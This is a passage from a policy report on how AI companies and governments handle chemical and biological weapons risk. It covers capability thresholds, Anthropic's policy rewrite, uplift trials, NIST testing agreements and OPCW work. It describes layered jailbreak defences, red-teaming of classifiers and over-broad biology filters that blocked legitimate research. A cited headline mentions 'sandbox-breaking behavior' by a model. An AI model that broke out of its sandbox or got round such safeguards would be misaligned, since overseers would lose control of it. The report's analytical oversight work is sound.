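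A company can also weaken a pledge without openly breaking it. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026. Frequent revision makes adherence harder to judge, because a company can meet its current policy while doing less than it originally promised. Revision may still be sensible when the technology changes this quickly, and a new version can be stricter than the old one.

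Competition puts the most pressure on the Seoul promise to stop developing a model if its risks are too high, and the company decides whether the model has crossed that threshold. A law like California's makes it riskier for a company to ignore its published framework, but the company still writes the framework, including the conditions under which it would have to stop.

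## Company thresholds for biological and chemical capability

Most company safety frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, the most common threshold is a model's ability to significantly help someone with little training make a known weapon.

### From threat to safeguard

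A company starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they lack and how an AI model could supply it. In the most common threat model, a person with a basic science education wants to make a known pathogen but lacks an expert's know-how. The company tests whether its AI model can provide that know-how and decides whether the results put it over the threshold. If they do, the company adds safeguards.

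Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, describes how staff test a new frontier model before its first public release. They run "early warning evaluations" based on specific attack scenarios and give the model the extra software and computing time that a determined attacker might use, because a weaker test makes a model look safer than it is. Google also sets an alert level below the threshold to flag a model before it becomes dangerous.

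When a model sets off the alert, staff and, where needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the threshold. If it is still far off, they may raise the capability level that triggers the alert. If the model has reached the threshold, they build safeguards, test them by attacking them, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside Google must accept the safety case before the model is released to the public.

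Google repeats the full assessment only when a new version's added abilities are enough to undermine the earlier decision. It can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

Companies base their thresholds on capability, but they could have used computing power or risk instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds compares the options. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A threshold based on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, would address what people care about, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. Capability is a compromise, since testers can measure it and it has some connection to harm.

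### The definitions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, which appear below as the Frontier Model Forum quoted them in May 2025. Google DeepMind uses a threshold called CBRN uplift level 1. In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for less severe attacks.

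| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons with catastrophic potential | For CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
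| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention | For High, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level: gives people with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | CBRN uplift level 1: gives the same people uplift that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

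The same model could meet one company's threshold and not another's. Suppose a model helps a trained virologist design a dangerous new pathogen but makes errors of judgement that the virologist must catch. OpenAI could class it as Critical if the help was enough for the expert to succeed. Anthropic would probably not class it as CB-2, which requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, throughout the project. Google's definition depends on the attacker's resources rather than their training, so it would cover a skilled virologist with little money.

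A model that helped someone build a radiological weapon could reach Google's threshold but would fall outside the other two companies' definitions. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but its current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

The point of comparison can matter even more. If a free model already gives novices good advice and a company is about to release an equally good one, the new model provides a lot of uplift compared with the tools of 2021 but none compared with what anyone can already download. The Frontier Model Forum explains that using a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting as public tools improve, though it may become too rigid as the wider risk changes.

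None of these definitions quantifies "significant" or "meaningful" help. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement, which makes it hard to compare one company's decision with another's.

### Why companies acted before they had proof

Anthropic was the first of the three to apply its stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In one of its trials, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which it had been able to do for earlier models, but it did not claim that the model had crossed it.

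In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If they could not, the company had to treat the model as though it might be dangerous.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High as a precaution. It gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in August.

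Waiting for proof would have been difficult because even experiments with harmless substitutes take months. Adding an unnecessary filter is also a much less serious mistake than leaving out a necessary one, since a company can loosen a filter later but can't undo an attack.

The drawback is that outsiders learn less from a precautionary rating. A High rating from OpenAI may mean that the model can help a novice make a weapon, or only that OpenAI isn't sure whether it can.

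### How the safeguards work

Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, on a page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to its policy. The safeguards against misuse have four layers:

1. Access controls decide which users get the standard filters and which get looser ones after the company has vetted them.
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones.
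3. Other models examine conversations afterwards. A cheap model scans for anything suspicious and passes it to a stronger one.
4. Staff respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, by retraining the classifiers or changing the model's instructions.

ASL-3 also includes security measures to stop people from stealing the model's weights. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic dropped the requirement that these measures protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that a jailbreak available to many users was a more likely route to a biological attack than theft by one of the few employees capable of stealing the weights. The argument is plausible, but it looks bad that the company relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it.

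Broad filters can be a serious nuisance to biologists. Anthropic offers its most capable model as Claude Fable, which is generally available, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic considered most of the original blocks unnecessary.

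Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The filters still stop most biology research tasks, which an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Organisations that need more can apply for Mythos through a life sciences verification programme.

Anthropic says the newer filters are as robust as the old ones. It pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it has also built an automated system to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a comparison of the system with the outsiders, based on attacks on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic had set itself the goal of matching or beating the outsiders' collective results with the system, and in October it declared, based on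 its own assessment, that it had met this goal almost three months early.

The filters also have to handle users who are already experts. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

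Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised the company's original promise as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

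For CB-1, what Anthropic recommends for all developers differs little in practice from what it promises to do itself. It still promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. The difference is larger for CB-2. Anthropic recommends that every developer with a model that reaches CB-2 be able to show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or do catastrophic harm by stealing it, but says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. For its own models, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

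Anthropic reasons that the danger to the public comes from all AI models together. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay one if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. But the policy defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, not by anything to do with weapons, so a model could reach CB-2 without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which commits it to very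 little.

Critics said the rewrite let down people who had relied on the old policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change openly but argues that the change will make it harder to build trust among AI companies and between them and governments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new version, maintains that the specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

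Anthropic's rivals had already given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google can consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but when each company can point to the others, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Fixed points of comparison, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, do not prevent this, because a company can acknowledge that its model provides substantial uplift and still release it.

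Anthropic paired the weaker promise with a requirement to explain itself more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it states whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees its mission, must approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. A Risk Report must have a full outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, though the Trust can ask for one at any time.

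Anthropic changed the CB-2 definition in May 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company terms, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for a leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks narrower, because a model could speed up an expert team considerably without replacing the specialist that the team lacks.

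Anthropic has since delayed its work on new models without a rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and said that early training of the next model would start about six weeks late. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and not a response to a safety risk. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time.

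### The findings of autumn 2026

Anthropic concluded between September and November 2026 that three of its strongest models each had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, says that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below the CB-2 threshold. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so Anthropic released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

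The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has some of the most informative results. Thirty-two participants used the model on a research scenario about either rare-earth elements or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

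Yet no report from these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited loosely relevant papers and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. It seems to be excellent at assisting with research but to have poor scientific judgement, which is much of what a team would want from a leading specialist.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but fairly objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. If scores rise a little with each model and no score is set as the threshold, the company can always describe the latest increase as modest. Anthropic says in its policy that AI is developing too rapidly for it to give much detail yet on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. It could still publish, before each round of testing, the results that would lead it to conclude that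 a model has.

### How a shared norm formed, and who departs from it

By May 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had roughly the same threshold. The Frontier Model Forum compared their frameworks and found slight variations on "non-expert uplift", which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with other resources. The companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring how much a model helps low-skilled attackers. Several also had thresholds for helping experts, but these varied more.

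The six companies are the Forum's members, so its "emerging consensus" mostly describes what they had already chosen, though the Forum also consulted academics and government officials. It treats crossing the threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards, because an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

METR compared twelve company frameworks, including those of developers outside the Forum such as Naver and G42, and found a similar pattern. Besides capability thresholds, the frameworks commonly cover model weight security, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting work and how often to test.

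Within this shared pattern, four other large developers made different choices:

- **Amazon** had a single threshold. The model must give a non-expert enough help to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon, beyond what other public tools offer. This is a demanding test, and it becomes harder to meet as public tools improve.
- **Microsoft** had three levels. The lowest, Medium, applies when a model gives some help to someone with a relevant doctorate who wants to develop a known weapon. It should therefore give an earlier warning than a threshold based only on novices.
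- **Meta** started from the outcome. It described attack scenarios and asked whether a small group with low or moderate skills could carry them out with the model's help. Its February 2025 framework said that it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled such an attack, and would not release one that gave significant help towards it.
- **xAI** set a limit on behaviour in its August 2025 framework. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, including ones about biological and chemical weapons.

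xAI's limit has the advantage of being a number, which an outsider with a suitable set of questions could check. But it measures how often the model refuses, not how dangerous its knowledge is. A model that knew a great deal about weapons could pass by refusing nearly every question, and then become dangerous if someone found a jailbreak or stole the weights.

### What written tests measure

Companies mostly use written tests to decide whether a model is near a threshold, because they are quick, cheap and safe to run. Models already outscore experts on the best of these tests. In 2025, researchers including staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

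High scores like these were one reason for concern in 2025, but a person who gets good advice may still fail in the laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the results of their randomised trial of 153 novices. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the laboratory steps of making a virus. One group had language models and the internet, and the other had only the internet.

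Very few people in either group completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the difference means almost nothing. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

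When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

The trial took place between June and August 2025, as Anthropic and OpenAI were applying their new safeguards. Someone who thought those safeguards premature could reasonably cite it, because it tested models from the same period, which did very well on written tests but made no clear difference to whether novices could complete the whole task. At the least, companies should not treat a high written score as a measure of how many more people could make a weapon.

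But the trial does not show that the precautions were a mistake. Only nine people completed the main measure, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. It also tested ordinary novices over one summer, whereas Anthropic's threshold at the time assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. A real attacker might be more persistent than the average volunteer and better at getting useful answers from a model. The threshold also concerns rare successes, which a trial this small is bad at detecting.

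Written tests are more useful for ruling out danger than for measuring it. If a model can't answer basic questions about laboratory problems, it is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. Once models beat experts, the tests can no longer provide that reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks can show what a model knows and can do alone, experts can judge its ideas, and uplift studies can test whether it helps people.

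Bench trials come closest to answering the real question, but they are slow. This one came out about six months after it ended, and by then companies were making decisions about newer models. Companies could run smaller trials more often, or start one before a model's release and tighten or loosen its safeguards when the results arrive.

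## Federal guidance and testing by NIST and its AI centre

Each AI company decides for itself how to measure whether a model has crossed a biological or chemical threshold. NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, is the federal body best placed to offer a common method. It writes guidance and develops tests, but it does not regulate AI companies, so it cannot order them to test a model or stop them from releasing one. Most of its work on AI and weapons comes from a very small centre that has had three names since 2023.

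### One centre, three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", although the institute had never had regulatory power. Its main job, testing advanced models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, stayed largely the same.

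In 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently because President Trump ordered agencies in September to stop saying "artificial intelligence". This new name changed even less. The first task on the centre's 2026 list is almost identical to the one that SSTI, an innovation policy non-profit, reproduced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The current list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the centre concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not mention nuclear weapons.

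The centre's guidance has changed more than its testing. The AI Safety Institute tried to advise developers on the whole problem of misuse, while its successors have written about narrower measurement questions, such as how to run automated tests. They have also worked on chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, a set of test questions that Scale AI built with the centre.

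Leadership turnover has probably harmed the centre more than its new names have. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre until the Commerce Department named a new director, which it expected to do within weeks.

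An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), says the centre still had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. The PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A company out of favour with the White House now has some reason to wonder who will see its test results, and a favoured company's good result will convince fewer people, though none of this shows that anyone has altered a result.

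### What AI 800-1 asks a developer to do

The centre's fullest guidance on weapons is NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary guide for developers of large general-purpose models. Its second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), has seven objectives, each with recommended practices.

Suppose a company is planning a language model that it expects to be better than its last one at solving laboratory problems. It would work through the objectives like this:

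1. Before training, the company looks at similar models already in use to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It writes "threat profiles" that set out who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to complete and where the model would help. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
2. It matches each worrying ability to safeguards, sets aside time and money for them, and decides what it will do if they turn out to be inadequate.
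3. If theft of the model would add to the risk, it secures the weights against outsiders and its own staff. It should adjust or halt development if it learns that theft has become more likely, until it has dealt with the problem.
4. It tests the model during and after training. Cheap tests come first, because they can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and more expensive ones follow if the results are worrying or unclear. A red team with resources close to a real attacker's also tries to get past the safeguards.
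5. It gathers evidence that the safeguards work before relying on them. It considers leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning after the release, and delays or limits the release if the remaining risk is too high.
6. Once the model is out, it looks for misuse with automated scans, backed up by human checks. It also promises not to take legal action against outside researchers who report flaws in good faith.
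7. It publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, shares more detail with other developers where that is safe, and reports incidents of misuse.

For each practice, the institute lists records that a company could keep, such as the red team's expertise and how much time it had. These lists may be the most useful part of the guide, because an auditor could use the records to check whether the company had done the work.

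The guide's main weakness is that it sets no limit on acceptable risk. A company judges the remaining risk against its own "risk tolerances", so a reckless company could follow all seven objectives and still release a dangerous model, though it would have to write down why it thought the release was acceptable. The institute acknowledged that safeguards are often brittle and that developers may lack the expertise to assess some misuse risks.

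### Chemical and biological misuse

Appendix D of the draft applies the guide to chemical and biological weapons. Another appendix covers cyberattacks, but none covers nuclear or radiological weapons.

The institute wanted government officials to supply suitable threat profiles and each company to test its model against them. Companies know what their models can do, but officials know more about likely attackers, and much of that knowledge is secret. In the appendix, the institute suggested three profiles for attackers who do not work for a state: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

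Most discussions of uplift cover the technical and practical barriers to each of these. The institute added motivational barriers. Someone might give up on a weapon because it looks too difficult or because they would need accomplices, and a helpful model could make the weapon seem easier and accomplices seem less necessary. The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use are based on what a person can achieve with a model's help, so they could miss this effect.

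The appendix describes four kinds of test:

| Test | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | The model answers hundreds or thousands of set questions | Quick and broad, but far from real use |
| Assistant task | The model gives guidance on a specific task, and graders score it | Measures the advice, not whether a person could follow it |
| Expert assessment | Specialists grade the model's answers or question it as an attacker might | Depends on each expert's judgement |
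| Uplift study | People attempt a task with and without the model | Generally the most reliable, but slow and expensive, especially in a laboratory |

When test results conflict, the institute advises companies to err on the side of caution. It also offers a shortcut for developers that cannot afford laboratory studies. If a new model does much worse on written questions about laboratory problems than a model whose uplift has already been measured in a laboratory study, the developer can reasonably conclude that the new model's risk is manageable. This seems sound for weaker models, but it does not help companies with the highest-scoring models, which are the ones that require difficult decisions.

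The advice on uplift studies is to recruit enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. Participants' skills and available time should match those of the attacker in the threat profile, and researchers should test those skills on the first day instead of relying on self-reports. Laboratory studies should allow several attempts at each task, because people tend to improve a lot after a first failure. Researchers should also look closely at the best performers, since a few of them could be dangerous even if the average gain is small.

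The 2025 trial of 153 novices, the best laboratory evidence so far, was too small to meet the first of these standards. Meeting it would probably require many more participants, and few organisations could pay for such a trial.

The institute thought that basic access restrictions and identity checks could reduce many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated attackers. A company might not need the strongest protection for its weights unless it expected well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reasoned similarly four months later, when it dropped its requirement to protect weights against sophisticated insiders.

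### The two drafts and the missing final version

The institute published its first draft in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The second draft followed on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes:

- The institute added the appendices on chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse and methods of measurement. The July draft had none of this detail.
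- It put more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.
- It adapted the guidance so that developers of open models could use it too.
- It added advice for other businesses, such as cloud providers and the platforms that host models.

The changes on marginal risk and open models matter most to companies that publish their weights. These companies would have struggled to follow guidance that relied on monitoring users or withdrawing access. The focus on marginal risk also gives them a fair defence if a model only repeats what is already in a library.

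But the institute also told developers to count existing AI models among the tools attackers already have. The baseline can therefore rise with each new model. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. By then President Trump had rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had given the institute part of its mandate and its definition of the models covered. The draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that the rescission did not affect, so NIST could have continued the work. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

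### The request on biological models and the AI Action Plan

AI 800-1 leaves out specialised tools such as protein design models. The institute had separately asked the public in October 2024 how developers should assess and reduce the risks of chemical and biological AI models. Appendix D of AI 800-1 describes such models as an important potential source of risk, but its only guidance is that evaluating them typically takes other methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the centre's next guide to testing, which covers language models and AI agents. Developers of biological design models, few of whom assess risks before release, therefore still have little federal advice on how to do so.

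The Trump administration set out its own biosecurity tasks in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. There were three, and progress on them has been uneven:

| Task | What the government has done |
|---|---|
| Make federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen, with real enforcement | The November 2026 policy does this, though it is not fully in force until October 2027 |
| Help DNA suppliers share data about suspicious customers | The November policy sends reports to federal authorities, which is not the same as suppliers warning one another |
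| Build and maintain tests of AI models for national security risks | CAISI expanded its testing agreements in May 2026 and worked on the chemistry questions with Scale AI |

None of the three tasks requires an AI developer to do anything, so the plan left the centre dependent on the companies' cooperation.

### Testing models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the centre since 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware counted these five as all the major American developers, although Meta is not among them.

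Under the agreements, government staff can test a model before its public release and continue to study it afterwards. CAISI said in its announcement that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure a model's knowledge as well as how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some tests can be run in classified settings, which is useful for weapons questions that a company's own staff may not be allowed to see.

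The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement gave this total but no results. Earlier in 2026, before it stopped publishing its research, the centre released some assessments, including ones of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download those models, so the centre had no developer's secrets to protect. There are good reasons to withhold details of a biological test, but the public cannot tell from a total whether any model did badly or whether its developer fixed the problem.

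The agreements are voluntary, so a company can presumably decline most requests. The announcement does not set a minimum testing period or require companies to wait for the results. Its use of the word "frequently" also implies that some developers have handed over only the version of a model with its safeguards in place. The centre's influence comes mostly from its usefulness to companies. It has access to government experts whom they cannot easily hire, and its findings lead to what it calls "voluntary product improvements".

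In May the White House was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos. It settled on a voluntary testing framework in August, but had not published the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Secrecy makes some sense for test questions, which lose their value once developers can train on them. There is much less reason to withhold the rules on who tests what and when, because outsiders cannot check whether companies follow a framework they have not seen.

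Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, also tests models by agreement with their developers. In joint pilot studies with the American institute, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use biology software. Testing the models alone would therefore have understated what a user with ordinary tools could do. Microsoft signed agreements with the British and American institutes at the same time, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A second government tester is valuable partly because it does not answer to the White House.

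### Whether unfinished guidance still counts

NIST's voluntary documents have often become mandatory. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, points out that federal contractors must now follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, which began as guidance. It advises companies to comment on NIST's latest draft on AI data centres because the draft's contents may end up in federal contracts. Companies that expect this have a reason to follow a draft early.

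Much of AI 800-1 also matches what leading companies do. For example, Anthropic scans conversations in two stages and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and both practices resemble what the institute recommends under the draft's sixth objective. But this is weak evidence that the draft influenced companies, because some had safety frameworks before the first version appeared.

The examples of NIST guidance becoming compulsory also involve finished documents. A contract can require a supplier to follow a final standard, but it would be odd to require compliance with a draft that may still change, and odder still with one that NIST seems to have dropped. The drafts probably helped people in the field agree on terms and on what a good test looks like, but they gave no one a way to hold a careless developer to account.

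The centre is also vulnerable because no statute establishes it. Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would require the Commerce Department to set up a permanent "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. This would be the centre's fourth name, and a later administration would need Congress to abolish the centre.

On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft guide to measuring uplift, described in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 and has another chance to complete guidance. Company thresholds depend on this measurement more than any other. A final version would give auditors and other governments a common method to cite, even if companies continued to set their own limits.

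## Chemical weapons: the treaty body and a dual-use chemistry benchmark

Unlike biological weapons, chemical weapons have a treaty organisation with its own inspectors, the OPCW. It has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and its scientific advisers have followed AI for more than a decade. But it has no authority over the companies that build AI models, and there is little public evidence on how much those models help with dangerous chemistry.

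### Listed chemicals and the general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, including two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have more legitimate uses, and industry makes many of those in Schedule 3 in bulk. The OPCW has separate inspection rules for each schedule and for plants that make unlisted chemicals.

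A general ban, known as the general purpose criterion, underlies the lists. According to the OPCW, any chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* gives the example of chlorine, which nobody may use to harm people even though it is not on any schedule.

The general ban came up in February 2026, when five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned by a lethal toxin that was in his body when he died. The toxin comes from a frog, but chemists can also make it. The OPCW's director-general at the time, Fernando Arias, replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people is prohibited "regardless of its origin or method of production", as he recounts in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the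 Executive Council* (2026). The same reasoning covers a molecule designed with AI.

Lists are much less effective against new molecules, because they cover only what their drafters have thought of. According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of scientific advisers, thousands of possible relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be just as lethal but fall outside current controls. AI can search these possibilities quickly, while member states have to agree on each change to the schedules.

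DNA suppliers have a similar problem with redesigned proteins, and some experts want them to screen by function instead of resemblance. The Convention goes further by defining chemical weapons by their purpose. This closes the legal gap, but inspectors can't see what someone intends to do with a chemical. The routine checks on unlisted chemicals are also designed for industrial plants. A small laboratory that made a new poison as a weapon would break the ban, but inspectors would probably learn of it only through intelligence or after an attack.

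The OPCW depends on governments to let its inspectors work, and they have had trouble even with a large state programme. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and in March 2026 Arias reported that 19 of the 26 issues raised about its declarations were still unresolved. He said new information supported the OPCW's earlier conclusion that the former government had withheld information about the programme's extent. On alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, he told member states that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

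### What the OPCW has done about AI

In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins warned in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that AI built to discover medicines could be used to design toxic chemicals. Their article became a standard reference in policy debates, and the OPCW's advisers cited it in 2026 when discussing checks on users of chemical design tools.

The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. In April, Arias met ten outside experts. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the organisations involved. In July, the OPCW (2024) launched a €260,000 research challenge for AI systems that could improve its work. It chose four projects. One, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, looked for chemical signatures that would help investigators compare samples of warfare agents.

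Morocco and the OPCW then held a global conference on AI and the Convention in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024, with 190 participants from 46 member states. Participants discussed risks and, according to the OPCW (2025), also stressed that AI's benefits should reach every region and help developing countries carry out the treaty. This early work focused more on using AI to enforce the Convention than on stopping people from using AI to break it.

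The working group began in January 2025 and had a year to report. Its 15 members came from 14 countries. The European Union and the United States helped to pay for it, and China hosted one of its meetings, which is a notable amount of cooperation for a subject this sensitive. Its report, published in March 2026, makes 16 recommendations. These bear most directly on misuse:

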